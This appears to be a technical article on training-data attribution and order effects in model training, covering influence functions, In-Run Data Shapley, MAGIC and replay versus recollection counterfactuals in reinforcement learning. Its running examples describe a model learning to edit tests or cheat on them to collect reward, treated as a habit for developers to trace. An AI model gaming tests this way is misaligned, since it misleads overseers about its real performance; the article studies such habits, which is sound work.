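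Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each kind + π(1 − π) Δᵢ Δⱼ.

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the two kinds of solution are equally likely, 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. The second term therefore peaks in the middle of the transition, and is largest for the samples on which the two kinds disagree most.

A transition between solutions can also reverse the sign of the influence. Suppose the losses on *i* and *j* have a covariance of 0.10 within each kind of solution, and the new kind has a loss 1 lower on *i* and 1 higher on *j*. The total covariance is 0.10 before the transition, −0.15 halfway through, and 0.10 afterward. Extra weight on *i* would therefore help *j* before and after the transition but harm it halfway through. The sign can also change permanently if the covariance differs between the old and new kinds of solution.

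This argument describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to ordinary gradient descent is incomplete. They tested the predictions in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. Every item was present at every step, but the network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

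These stages follow from the equation for feature strength, in which distinctions with a larger *s* grow sooner. Starting from a strength of 0.001, a distinction with *s* = 1 reaches half its final strength after about 3.5 units of time, while one with *s* = 0.5 takes about 6.2.

The same equation gives a simple example of two checkpoints that look alike but learn differently. Let *s* = 1, and suppose a feature has a strength of 0.001 in one model and 0.01 in another. If the loss is ½(1 − σ)², the two losses differ by less than 2%. After 2.5 more units of the same training, the feature reaches about 13% of its final strength in the first model and 60% in the second. A small head start also mattered in the movie-quote experiment, but here the two losses are nearly equal before the further training.

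In the network of plants and animals, training on the item "dog" first helped the network learn "sparrow" and later harmed it. Early on, the network learned from "dog" the features that all animals share. Later, it was learning what makes a dog a mammal, and because it hadn't yet separated mammals from birds, it applied what it learned to "sparrow" too. These effects were estimated, but retraining the network without "dog" directly showed the same pattern, including the change from help to harm. The researchers had chosen the estimation method's sampling settings to agree with the retraining results, so the close match between the two isn't independent evidence for the method.

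They also removed "dog" for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. They measured these effects during the 100 passes, so the results show the immediate effect of removing "dog", not how much of that effect lasted to the end of training.

Language models showed similar reversals. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, opening and closing brackets briefly helped each other, then interfered as the model learned to tell them apart. Another experiment tested timing directly, using induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "A B" has occurred, the model learns to predict "B" after the next "A".

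Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they quadrupled the weight of induction examples for a single 500-step block. Without any extra weight, the parts of the model that perform induction formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight near the beginning of training delayed them or kept them from forming properly, and extra weight from step 2,000 made little difference. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as about step 5,000.

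Every run started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. Only the timing of the extra weight differed, and that was enough to reverse the sign of the result. The paper doesn't report repeating the experiment from other starting parameters, so the exact boundaries between harmful and helpful periods may not generalize.

### What a before-and-after comparison measures

Developers often measure a stage by testing the checkpoints on either side of it. For a stage *S* that starts from weights θ, this gives

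change across the stage = *B*(*S*(θ)) − *B*(θ),

where *S*(θ) stands for the weights after the stage. The result is a joint product of *S* and θ. In the refusal experiment, the identical DPO stage removed 24.0, 32.2 or 37.8 points, depending on the last text the model had read. Any of these is a correct measurement of what DPO did to that model, but none of them is a property of the preference data alone.

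The measured effect of the earlier text depends just as much on what came next. Compared with web text, safety text lowered refusal by 1.3 points when tested before DPO and raised it by 6.9 points when tested afterward. The 8.2-point difference comes from combining safety text with DPO. In a case like this, testing the checkpoints just before and after an early environment would miss the larger effect that appears later. Running a short trial of the next stage from both checkpoints would be more likely to find it.

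None of these studies compares checkpoints that differ only in an earlier reinforcement learning environment. They do show that pretraining can leave hidden differences between checkpoints that behave alike, and that reinforcement learning can reveal them. Earlier reinforcement learning probably leaves such differences at least sometimes, but their typical size is unknown.

The same dependence on history limits machine unlearning, a shortcut for ablation that tries to remove the effect of particular data from a finished model without repeating the whole training run. Ideally, the result would behave exactly like a model retrained without those data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods cannot, in general, achieve this if they use only gradients from the data to be removed and ignore the order of the training stages.

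The earlier example of two opposing environments shows why the history matters. If A and then B each move the score 80% of the way to their targets, the final score is −0.64. If A moves it only 20% of the way and B moves it 70%, the final score is the same. Yet retraining without A would give −0.80 in the first case and −0.70 in the second. A method that uses only the finished model and the data from A must return the same answer for both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

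The paper's experiments fine-tuned models on the same stages in different orders and then applied unlearning. The resulting drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varied by over 20% between orders. The order also affected whether the models shifted toward paraphrases of the removed material or toward other concepts. So if a developer unlearns an environment and a habit disappears, they can't assume that a training run without that environment would have avoided the habit.

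## What does attribution inside a single run measure?

Removing an environment and training the model again is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the result from a single run. These methods rely on records such as saved weights, gradients and the data the model saw at each step. The classical method, the influence function, mainly needs the final weights θ and the training data. If *f* measures the behavior of interest, the influence function estimates that removing a training example *z* would change *f* by

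∇*f*(θ) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, *z*),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and *H* is the Hessian of the loss on all the training data.

This formula does not depend on when the model saw *z*. As Wang, Song and colleagues point out, two copies of an example get the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end.

This can be misleading in the earlier example, where environments A and B pull a score toward +1 and −1 and each phase closes 80% of the distance. If the model starts at 0 and trains on A, then B, then A again, its score ends at 0.672. It would end at 0.640 without the opening A phase and at −0.640 without the closing one. The two A phases have the same content, and the influence function assigns each of them 0.11, but the opening one adds 0.032 to the final score and the closing one adds 1.312.

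### Removing an example from one step

Wang, Song and colleagues use trajectory-specific leave-one-out, a measure that depends on timing and that they trace to 2019 work by Hara and colleagues. It measures how the final model would change if one example were removed from the step at which it was used, while the starting weights, the other data and their order stayed the same. An example used twice gets a separate score for each use.

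Measuring this directly would take a new run for every score, but calculus provides an estimate. Suppose the model uses *z* at step *s* and trains by plain gradient descent with step size η. Without *z*, the weights after that step would differ by

δₛ₊₁ = ηₛ ∇ℓ(θₛ, *z*).

At the next step, the original model and the altered one train on the same batch from slightly different weights. If *H*ₖ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step *k*, their gradients differ by about *H*ₖδₖ. The difference in weights therefore becomes

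δₖ₊₁ ≈ δₖ − ηₖ*H*ₖδₖ = (*I* − ηₖ*H*ₖ) δₖ,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Repeating this calculation for every step up to the end of training, at step *T*, gives

δ_T ≈ [product of (*I* − ηₖ*H*ₖ) over all later steps *k*] × ηₛ ∇ℓ(θₛ, *z*).

Wang, Song and colleagues call this vector the data value embedding of *z*. Removing *z* from step *s* changes the final behavior by about ∇*f*(θ_T) · δ_T.

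The gradient on the right describes how the example changed the model at the step that used it, and the product describes how much of that change remained after later training. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature *h*, each later step multiplies the change by 1 − η*h*, so the whole change remains where the curvature is zero.

When the model trains on A and then B, each phase is equivalent to one step with η = 0.8 and a curvature of 1. A raises the score by 0.80, and B multiplies that difference by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, leaving 0.16. This is exactly the effect of removing A.

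### What survival means

The 0.2 is the share of the difference between the runs with and without A that remains, not the share of the behavior. The factor doesn't depend on B's target. If B also pulled the score toward +1, the model would end at 0.96 with A and 0.80 without it, and A's leave-one-out score would still be 0.16. The behavior would be stronger than it was before B, but the model would have learned most of it from B even without A.

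Wang, Song and colleagues argue that an early text about quantum computing, for example, loses influence on a language model if many similar texts follow, because the model could have learned the same things from them. They distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting because an example's influence falls most when later examples resemble it.

The surviving difference can also be larger than the original one. In the test-editing example, the later environment's reward increased an early difference from 4 points to about 90.

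The immediate effect isn't a pure measure of content either, because the gradient depends on the weights at the time.

Calculating the full Hessian at every step would be impractical for a language model. Wang, Song and colleagues replace it with a sum of products of the examples' gradients, which they compress and save during training. They then work backward from the last step to compute the examples' embeddings. For Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, the method used 171 gigabytes of storage and processed examples about 16 times as fast as an efficient version of the influence function. A developer can then use the embeddings to score any differentiable measure of behavior with a simple multiplication, even one chosen after training.

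This shortcut limits the method's use for studying priming because the approximate Hessian has no negative curvature. If the steps are small, a difference in the weights can shrink or persist but never grow. The method could therefore underestimate an early environment's effect when later training amplifies it.

### Three periods of influence

In 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues used these scores to compare the influence of data from different parts of a run. They trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Influence was briefly very high at the start, was low for much of the early and middle part of training, and then rose gradually until the end.

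One proposed explanation for the earliest data's influence is that gradients were large at first and then shrank quickly, so later updates did little to undo the first ones. After this early period, later examples had more influence because fewer similar examples followed them.

The researchers tested whether these periods matter in practice by selecting training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the compute. Selecting only in the opening period, which lasted less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. These results support the idea that the choice of data matters most near the beginning and end of training. They don't show what would happen if the same data were moved from one period to another.

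The researchers divided each score by the learning rate, which is part of a batch's real influence, so if the learning rate falls toward the end of a run, late batches change the model less than the curve suggests. They also checked individual scores against retraining for only one model, a small image classifier.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that errors in this kind of score grow with the number of training steps after the data is used. The scores are therefore likely to be least accurate for the earliest data, which is another reason to doubt the exact height of the early peak.

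Another experiment shows that when a model sees a text can matter more than what the text says. Wang, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, for three passes over a set of Wikipedia articles. They looked for the training text with the most influence on a training passage about a military video game. After one pass, the most influential text was an article about the history of war. The passage itself ranked lower because the model had seen it during the period of low influence. After the second and third passes, the passage ranked first.

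### Adding up credit step by step

Another family of methods records what each example does at the moment of use and leaves out what happens afterward. If the model uses *z* at step *t*, the credit for that step is

−ηₜ ∇*f*(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, *z*).

This is approximately the immediate change in *f* caused by *z*. The total credit for *z* is the sum over every step that used it. Unlike the leave-one-out estimate, the formula contains no product over later steps and uses the slope of the behavior at that step rather than at the end of training.

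*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule from the Shapley value. Computing the usual Shapley value requires training models on many subsets of the data. The paper's method, In-Run Data Shapley, instead applies the idea to one update at a time, based on how the loss would have changed if that update had used only part of its batch. For a small enough step, the examples' contributions add up, so each example's Shapley value is its own term in that sum. The result matches an idealized version of TracIn (2020).

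A more precise version adds a term for interactions within the batch, so that near-identical examples share credit. In tests on GPT-2, the simple version usually estimated the change in loss from one update with an error below 10%, and the more precise version with an error below 4%. The simple version added almost nothing to training time, while the more precise one roughly doubled it.

Because the credits add up to the total change over the run, a developer can group them by source and by time. Wang, Mittal and colleagues did this for a GPT-2 model trained on 16 kinds of text, testing its loss on a mathematical passage. Scientific papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages helped during the first few steps, but their credit soon became negative and then approached zero. A similar record for reinforcement learning environments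 could show when each one pushed the model toward a habit.

These scores can also help improve training data. The more precise version gave about 16% of the texts negative scores. A new model trained without those texts reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

The developer has to choose the test before training starts, which is the main inconvenience when tracing an unexpected habit. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints to approximate the credits afterward. The data value embedding avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the test.

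### Two correct answers about the same environment

The two approaches give A very different scores when the model trains on A and then B.

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step credit | +0.80 | −1.44 | −0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.16 | −1.44 | −1.28 |

Only the step-by-step credits add up to the final score of −0.64. They measure how the score changed while the model trained on each environment. The leave-one-out scores measure how the final model would differ without each environment, and these differences need not add up to the final score.

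The gap between 0.80 and 0.16 arises because the methods treat erasure differently. Starting from 0, B would lower the score by 0.80. Here it lowers the score by 1.44, because it also undoes 0.64 of A's effect. Step-by-step credit counts that 0.64 only against B, while leave-one-out also subtracts it from A's contribution.

With priming, the early environment's step-by-step credit is instead lower than its leave-one-out effect. In the test-editing example, step-by-step credit gives the early environment 4 points and the later one 86. Leave-one-out gives the early environment about 90 points, because the model would have learned very little from the later one without it. A developer who sees only the step-by-step credits might dismiss the early environment, even though it made the habit possible.

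Neither method shows that A would have raised the score by 1.44 if it had come last. (B's score of −1.44 has the same size only because the two environments mirror each other.) Calculating the figure for A requires its gradient in a model with a score of −0.80, and the model in this run never reached that state.

A developer could instead calculate A's gradient at the final checkpoint, where the score is −0.64, and predict an increase of 1.312. That figure is the effect of training on A a second time, after the model has already trained on A and B. It is close to 1.44 in this example because little of A's earlier effect remains. In a real model, the developer wouldn't know how close the two figures were.

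### From single examples to a whole environment

The obvious way to score an environment is to add up the scores of all its examples:

score of environment *e* = sum of the scores for every use of every example from *e*.

This works for step-by-step credit if each step is small enough. It can fail badly for leave-one-out, even if every individual score is exact.

Suppose the A phase consists of 160 small steps with η = 0.01, which together close 80% of the distance to its target. The step-by-step credits add up to the correct 0.80. After the B phase, removing any one step of A would lower the final score by about 0.0004. These effects sum to 0.065, but removing the whole A phase would lower the score by 0.16.

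The sum is too small because the steps of A partly compensate for one another. If one step is missing, the model is slightly farther from A's target, so the later steps move it more. If all of them are missing, no steps remain to compensate. The error therefore grows as the developer removes more of the phase. The sum is within 1% of the true effect for two of the 160 steps, but captures about 65% of it for half the steps and about 40% for the whole phase.

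Adding up scores can also exaggerate an effect, because the sum counts a habit twice if it requires two groups of examples together.

### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually check these methods by removing random subsets of the data and retraining the model on the rest. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means that both put the removals in the same order.

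*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), one of the most accurate methods so far, fixes all the randomness in a run and calculates the exact derivative of the final result with respect to the weight on each training example. The calculation goes backward through every update and includes the optimizer's internal state. It produces a separate contribution for each step before adding them together, so a developer could measure the effects of an environment's early and late uses separately.

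With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the fine-tuned language model Gemma-2B. The best competing methods reached about 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, because the derivative is exact only for infinitely small changes.

How fast accuracy falls depends on the model and its training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on a similar image classifier and measured a correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the training data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases. Both studies removed small random subsets drawn from throughout the training set. This is an easier test than removing a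 whole environment, which may hold most of the examples of one kind.

MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a new backward calculation for each quantity of interest. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by covering 500 test items with 50 calculations. With 1% of the data missing, their best method had a correlation of only 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model.

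A developer studying one habit may be able to avoid this loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that a single backward calculation can handle any weighted combination of test items, such as the average over hundreds of prompts. The measure must change smoothly with the model's weights, so the developer could use the probability of writing "goblin" but not a count of responses that contain the word.

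The training process must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data lead to predictable changes in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training methods don't meet this condition without adjustment. Starting the analysis after a few hundred steps of training often helps, but then the scores leave out the data from those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying calculation, applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

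### The optimizer and the length of the run

Developers usually train language models with AdamW or Adam. Because these optimizers scale each update by past gradient sizes, removing an example changes the current update and the scale of later ones. The data value embedding and the original In-Run Data Shapley leave out this effect because they assume plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts step-by-step credit to Adam.

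Deng and colleagues made a similar correction to trajectory-specific leave-one-out. They compared their version with a calculation based on the data value embedding, using retrained models as the standard. The table shows the rank correlations for some of their tests.

| Model | Learning rate | Corrected for AdamW | Plain gradient descent assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
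| Small image classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The correction helped in every case, but for the image classifier and Llama, the learning rate mattered at least as much. Larger updates take the model farther from the path the estimate is based on, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. In the small image models, the corrected scores ranked examples almost perfectly near the end of training at all three learning rates tested.

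This pattern is unfortunate for questions about order, because estimates are less reliable for early environments, where it matters much more whether an effect survives later training. Estimates can be very good for environments at the end of training, but their effects have little later training to survive. Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal that developers can calculate without retraining. In small image models, its rank correlation with the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help identify the least trustworthy scores.

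The problem can become severe in a long run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward through training. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, neither clearly better than chance.

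Short windows worked much better. The researchers took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps, and scored only the data from those steps. The correlation was at least 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, where the model was just starting to solve the test problems. The lower correlation fits the earlier finding that an example's influence can change rapidly while a model is learning a skill. In the smaller model, one 400-step window had a correlation of −0.08, although it also used a different batch size from the successful windows.

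Checking scores for individual examples takes many training runs. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), random variation between runs often hides the effect of removing one example. A check on 50 examples in *LoRIF* (2026) took 2,550 training runs because it averaged results over 50 random seeds. Removing a whole environment should have a larger effect, which is easier to detect but harder to predict by adding up small effects.

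### What an accurate score can miss

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also removed entire categories of arithmetic data. They started from a checkpoint of the larger model that solved 17 of 200 test problems, then continued training for eight passes over a fixed set of text. When they removed a random eighth of the text, the model solved 148 problems. When they instead removed all the worked examples, which also made up an eighth of the text, it solved none.

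Yet the average score of a worked example in the short windows was close to zero. Some examples had large helpful scores and others had large harmful ones, so they mostly canceled out. A developer who averaged the scores might have concluded that worked examples hardly mattered. The comparison is imperfect because removing the category affected much more training than a 100-step window covers. The worked examples were also the only category in the same format as the test, so removing them may have hurt the model's handling of the format as well as its arithmetic.

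The researchers got a more informative summary of the scores by measuring how often each category appeared among the 5% most helpful and 5% most harmful pieces of text. This ranked the four arithmetic categories in the same order as the damage from removing them. With four categories, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

The scores for individual pieces of text also depended heavily on the run. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same pieces had almost no correlation with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09). The differences between categories were much more consistent. Attribution may therefore be more useful for comparing environments than for finding the individual tasks responsible for a habit, if the developer doesn't rely on a simple sum.

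A score can predict retraining almost perfectly and still miss the effect of earlier training, as an experiment by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues shows. They trained one small model on computer code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, then gave both the same 800-step course in arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the one trained on web text solved 26.

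For windows within the arithmetic course, MAGIC's scores had correlations of 0.995 and 0.996 with retraining for the two models. But the scores covered only data from those windows, so they couldn't account for the fivefold difference in what the models learned from the course. A developer with only the web-text model could have measured the influence of each piece of arithmetic text precisely without discovering that the same text would have taught another model far more.

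None of these tests used reinforcement learning, which Deng and colleagues leave for future work. The methods for scoring removals also hold the later training data fixed, as Rege points out, whereas in reinforcement learning a change to the model changes the attempts it later learns from.

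## What changes when the model generates its own training data?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so skipping one update would change the attempts it later learns from. Asking what would have happened without that update can therefore mean two things. In the replay counterfactual, the model that skipped the update trains on the original model's attempts, while in the recollection counterfactual it trains on its own.

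In the earlier example of test editing, the early environment's effect is about 90 points under recollection but only 24 points under replay. Under recollection, the habit ended at 91% with the early environment and 1.6% without it. Under replay, the model that enters the later stage at 1% trains on attempts recorded from the model that entered at 5%, which contain far more rewarded edits than it would have written itself. With a simple update that subtracts the batch's average reward, those attempts raise the log-odds of editing by the same amount for either model, so the model without the early environment reaches 67%.

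If the later stage lasts 130 units of time instead of 40, the habit becomes common with or without the early environment. Replay and recollection then give nearly the same answer, 4 points for replay and 5 for recollection.

The removal scores for a single run, including MAGIC and the data value embedding, all estimate the replay answer.

### Splitting the effect in two

Rege treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the model gathers data that depend on its current weights, then learns from them. To study one event in round *t*, Rege multiplies the event's contribution to the update by a factor that equals 1 in the original run. If the factor is 0, the model still gathers the event's data but learns nothing from them. The data from rounds up to and including *t* stay the same, while in later rounds the model gathers data again with its changed weights. This is recollection; reusing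 the original data in those later rounds would be replay.

The influence of the event is the rate at which the final behavior changes as the factor rises. Let *c* be one possible sequence of data after round *t*, let *F*(*c*) be the final behavior that the original model would reach after that sequence, and let *q*′(*c*) be the rate at which the sequence's probability changes with the factor. The product rule then gives

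recollection influence = average replay influence + Σ *q*′(*c*) *F*(*c*),

where the average and the sum cover every possible sequence. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the rates *q*′(*c*) add up to 0. The second term therefore disappears if every sequence leads to the same final behavior. It also disappears if the later data don't depend on the model, as in supervised training on a fixed dataset.

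Suppose that after an update, a model is equally likely to generate either of two sequences of training data. Training on the first produces a habit in 10% of conversations, and training on the second produces it in 30%. Removing the update doesn't change these rates, but it lowers the chance of the second sequence from 50% to 40%. The replay effect is therefore zero for both sequences, but if the data is collected again without the update, the average rate of the habit falls from 20% to 18%.

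Rege uses a case with two rounds to prove that a developer cannot, in general, work out the second term by replaying many different sequences. The second round is a coin toss, and its result becomes the final behavior, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In the original run the coin is fair. If the factor on the first event rises by ε, the chance of heads becomes 1/(1 + e^(−γε)), where γ describes how strongly the environment responds to the model.

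Replaying heads gives 1 and replaying tails gives 0, whatever the value of γ. But the recollection influence is γ/4, which can be positive, negative or zero. So someone who knew the original probability of every future and the result of every replay still couldn't tell whether the event made heads more or less likely.

Neither counterfactual moves the event from round *t* to another round. Re-collecting the data accounts for the data that followed, but it doesn't estimate what the same environment would teach in a different round.

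### A bandit in which the answers have opposite signs

The difference can be more serious than an underestimate. Rege demonstrates this with a two-round bandit, a simple learning problem in which a learner chooses between two slot-machine arms each round. The final behavior is the learner's probability of choosing arm 1. After a reward of 1, the log-odds of the chosen arm rise by the learning rate η divided by the probability of having chosen that arm, so less likely choices change the learner more. A reward of 0 changes nothing.

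The proof covers a range of settings. In this example, arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 gives one 95% of the time. The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing arm 1, chooses it, and receives a reward. With η at about 0.27, the resulting update raises that chance to 50%. This update is the event to remove. In the second round, η is 1.5 and three things can happen.

| Second round | Chance with first update | Chance without it | Final probability of arm 1 with first update | Final probability without it |
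|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Arm 0 pays | 47.5% | 71.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Arm 0 pays nothing | 2.5% | 3.8% | 50% | 25% |

With the first update, the final probability of arm 1 averages 51.1%. Replay uses the final probabilities without the update but keeps the original chances, and the average is 52.3%. Recollection also uses the new chances, and the average is 28.8%. Removing the update therefore raises the average final probability by 1.2 points under replay and lowers it by 22.3 points under recollection.

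Replay has the opposite sign because of the first row. A learner that still has only a 25% chance of choosing arm 1 gets a larger push when it is made to repeat the recorded choice of that arm and earn a reward, so it ends up favoring the arm even more. If it chose for itself, though, that learner would make the choice half as often. Rege's theorem covers small changes to the factor, not its complete removal, but a small change gives the same pair of signs with these settings.

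The main text of Rege's paper instead attributes the reversal to a reward of zero that drives the learner toward the better arm, but a zero reward has no effect under the paper's own update rule. The formal proof uses a reward of 1, as here.

### When replay is close enough

The second-round update in this bandit is very large, since one reward can move the learner from 50% to 95%. For small learning rates, Rege proves that the gap between the two influences is of order η², provided the probability of each arm stays between some minimum *c* and 1 − *c*. If η is constant, *N* rounds remain, and the measured behavior changes no faster than the probability of arm 1, then

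gap ≤ *N*²η² / (16*c*³).

One factor of η comes from how far the event moves the learner, and the other from how far later rounds can make the outcomes diverge. The replay influence is usually proportional to η, so for a fixed number of rounds it dominates once η is small enough.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With *c* = 0.25 and η = 0.01, after five rounds the bound is already as large as the largest possible replay influence. The true gap may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The result also covers only this bandit.

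An unexpected habit may violate both conditions, because it often starts out rare and training may continue for hundreds of updates. The test-editing example assumes infinitely small steps, yet its two answers differ widely, at 24 and 90 points, because it takes correspondingly many steps and the probability of editing starts close to zero.

Rege also describes a compromise between replay and recollection. The altered model gathers its own data for *L* rounds, then trains for the rest of the run on data from the distribution that the original model would have produced. Setting *L* = 0 gives replay, and setting *L* to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection.

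The error from stopping at *L* is exactly the sum of the contributions from the rounds left out. Each contribution is at most the product of how much of the change to the model remains, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the final behavior depends on which data appear. If the remaining change shrinks by 20% per round and the other two factors stay constant, re-collecting data for ten rounds leaves an error of at most about 11% of the bound on the total gap. If earlier training primes a habit that later rewards amplify, the change grows, and stopping after a few rounds can miss most of the effect.

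### What the records of a language model can reveal

Records can sometimes identify the recollection answer. Rege proves this for systems in which the learner affects future data only through its actions. In reinforcement learning on language models, the actions are the model's outputs, and the condition holds if the prompts follow a fixed schedule and the verifier never changes. Tools may respond to them, as long as the weights affect the responses only through the outputs.

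In such a system, the prompts and rewards have the same probabilities for both models once the outputs are given. The chance that the altered model would produce a recorded future is therefore the original chance multiplied by

Λ = product over later outputs of (altered model's probability / original model's probability).

A developer could replay the altered model on each recorded future, multiply the resulting behavior by Λ, and average the results. This requires the training code and the probabilities that both models assign to the outputs. It also requires overlap, meaning that the original model could have produced every future that the altered model could produce. Ordinary sampling gives every token some chance, but sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens can break this condition. A habit can also break it if the original model has learned it so fully that, in practice, it never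 does anything else.

This calculation averages over many possible futures from the same point in training, but a developer usually has only one. The ratios also vary too much to be useful over a long run. Suppose that removing an update changes a token's probability from 50% to 50.007%, and that every later token shifts by a similar amount. A run with 1,000 steps, 500 attempts per step and 2,000 tokens per attempt produces a billion tokens, so the logarithm of Λ would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A few runs would dominate the average, and the developer would need roughly 500 million recorded runs to match the precision of one new run of the altered model.

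Rege gives a version for infinitesimal changes to the update that replaces the product with a sum, so the noise grows much more slowly. But that calculation has to follow the change in the weights through every later update, which brings back the accumulating errors of the single-run methods. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing a whole environment, because that change is far from infinitesimal.

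### Filters and schedulers that respond to the model

Many training systems don't use a fixed schedule of prompts. A common alternative is a pass-rate filter, which drops prompts the model always or never solves. *Behavior Injection* (2025) gives a reason for this filter under GRPO. For a small on-policy step, a prompt's influence on performance elsewhere is proportional to √(α(1 − α)), where α is the model's success rate on the prompt. The influence is zero at 0% and 100% and, other things being equal, largest at 50%.

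When a model learns a habit in an early environment, a filter can make that habit affect which tasks the model sees later, as well as how it attempts them. For example, a model may be able to pass a certain coding task only by editing the tests. If it edits them in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a pass about 8% of the time. If it edits them in 5% of attempts, that rises to about 34%, so a system that replaces groups without a pass would fill more of each batch with tasks that reward cheating.

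The effect may still be identifiable. Rege's condition allows the choice of prompts to depend on anything in the recorded history. If the filter uses only recorded attempts and scores, the same record leads to the same choice whichever model produced it, so the filter cancels out of Λ. The developer doesn't need to know the filter's rule, but the record must include the attempts on prompts that the filter rejected, because those attempts helped determine the later data.

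Some selection methods depend on the model more directly. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) argues that an example's importance changes during training, and proposes selecting data throughout the run instead of once beforehand. If a selector reads the weights or runs separate tests, the developer needs its rule and a log of its inputs to include the probability of each choice in Λ. A strict cutoff may still break overlap, because a slightly different model could fall on the other side and receive an environment that the original would never have received at that point.

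If the scheduler's rule is unknown, the records aren't enough to predict how it would respond to an altered model. Two schedulers can behave identically in the original run and respond in opposite ways once the model is altered. The coin-toss proof shows this if the choice of prompt replaces the coin. The decisions of human reviewers who pull environments after watching the model are hard to reconstruct for the same reason, unless the reviewers write down what they saw and how they decided.

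A responsive scheduler can also cause confounding in the strict sense when a developer compares finished runs. In the earlier example of a debugging environment, suppose half of all runs produce models that are weak at programming. Weak models end up cheating on 20% of tests and strong ones on 4%, regardless of the schedule. If the scheduler gives the debugging environment early to 90% of the weak models and 10% of the strong ones, the models that had it early cheat on 18.4% of tests and the others on 5.6%. Early debugging appears to add 12.8 percentage points of cheating, although it has no effect.

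If the log contains the programming scores that the scheduler used, the developer can remove the false effect by comparing weak models with weak ones and strong models with strong ones. This fails if the scheduler sent every weak model there early and every strong one late, because neither group would then contain both early and late models to compare. Adding a little randomness to the schedule, and recording the probability of each choice, would preserve some of these comparisons.

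### Attribution within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of changing data by looking at one round at a time. It studies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of the model's own experience and then makes several updates on it. The batch stays fixed during those updates, so replay and recollection don't diverge until the model collects its next batch.

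Their score for a record adds up a form of step-by-step credit over the updates in that round. The behavior of interest can be a particular action in a particular situation, or an estimate of the total reward the model will earn. A positive score means the record strengthens the action or improves learning.

Researchers tested the scores in six environments, including driving, navigation and simulated walking. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice, many of the most harmful records had badly wrong estimates of how good an action was. The researchers checked this by running the agent many times from the same situations. In a driving environment, they followed how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records showed slowing down with a good result, or another action with a bad one, in almost any situation. Later, most of them involved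 a car ahead. Near the end of learning, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise.

The driving result matters for attribution because similar records can contribute to the same habit in different ways at different stages of training. A list of influential records from only the last few rounds would miss the earlier records that established the behavior.

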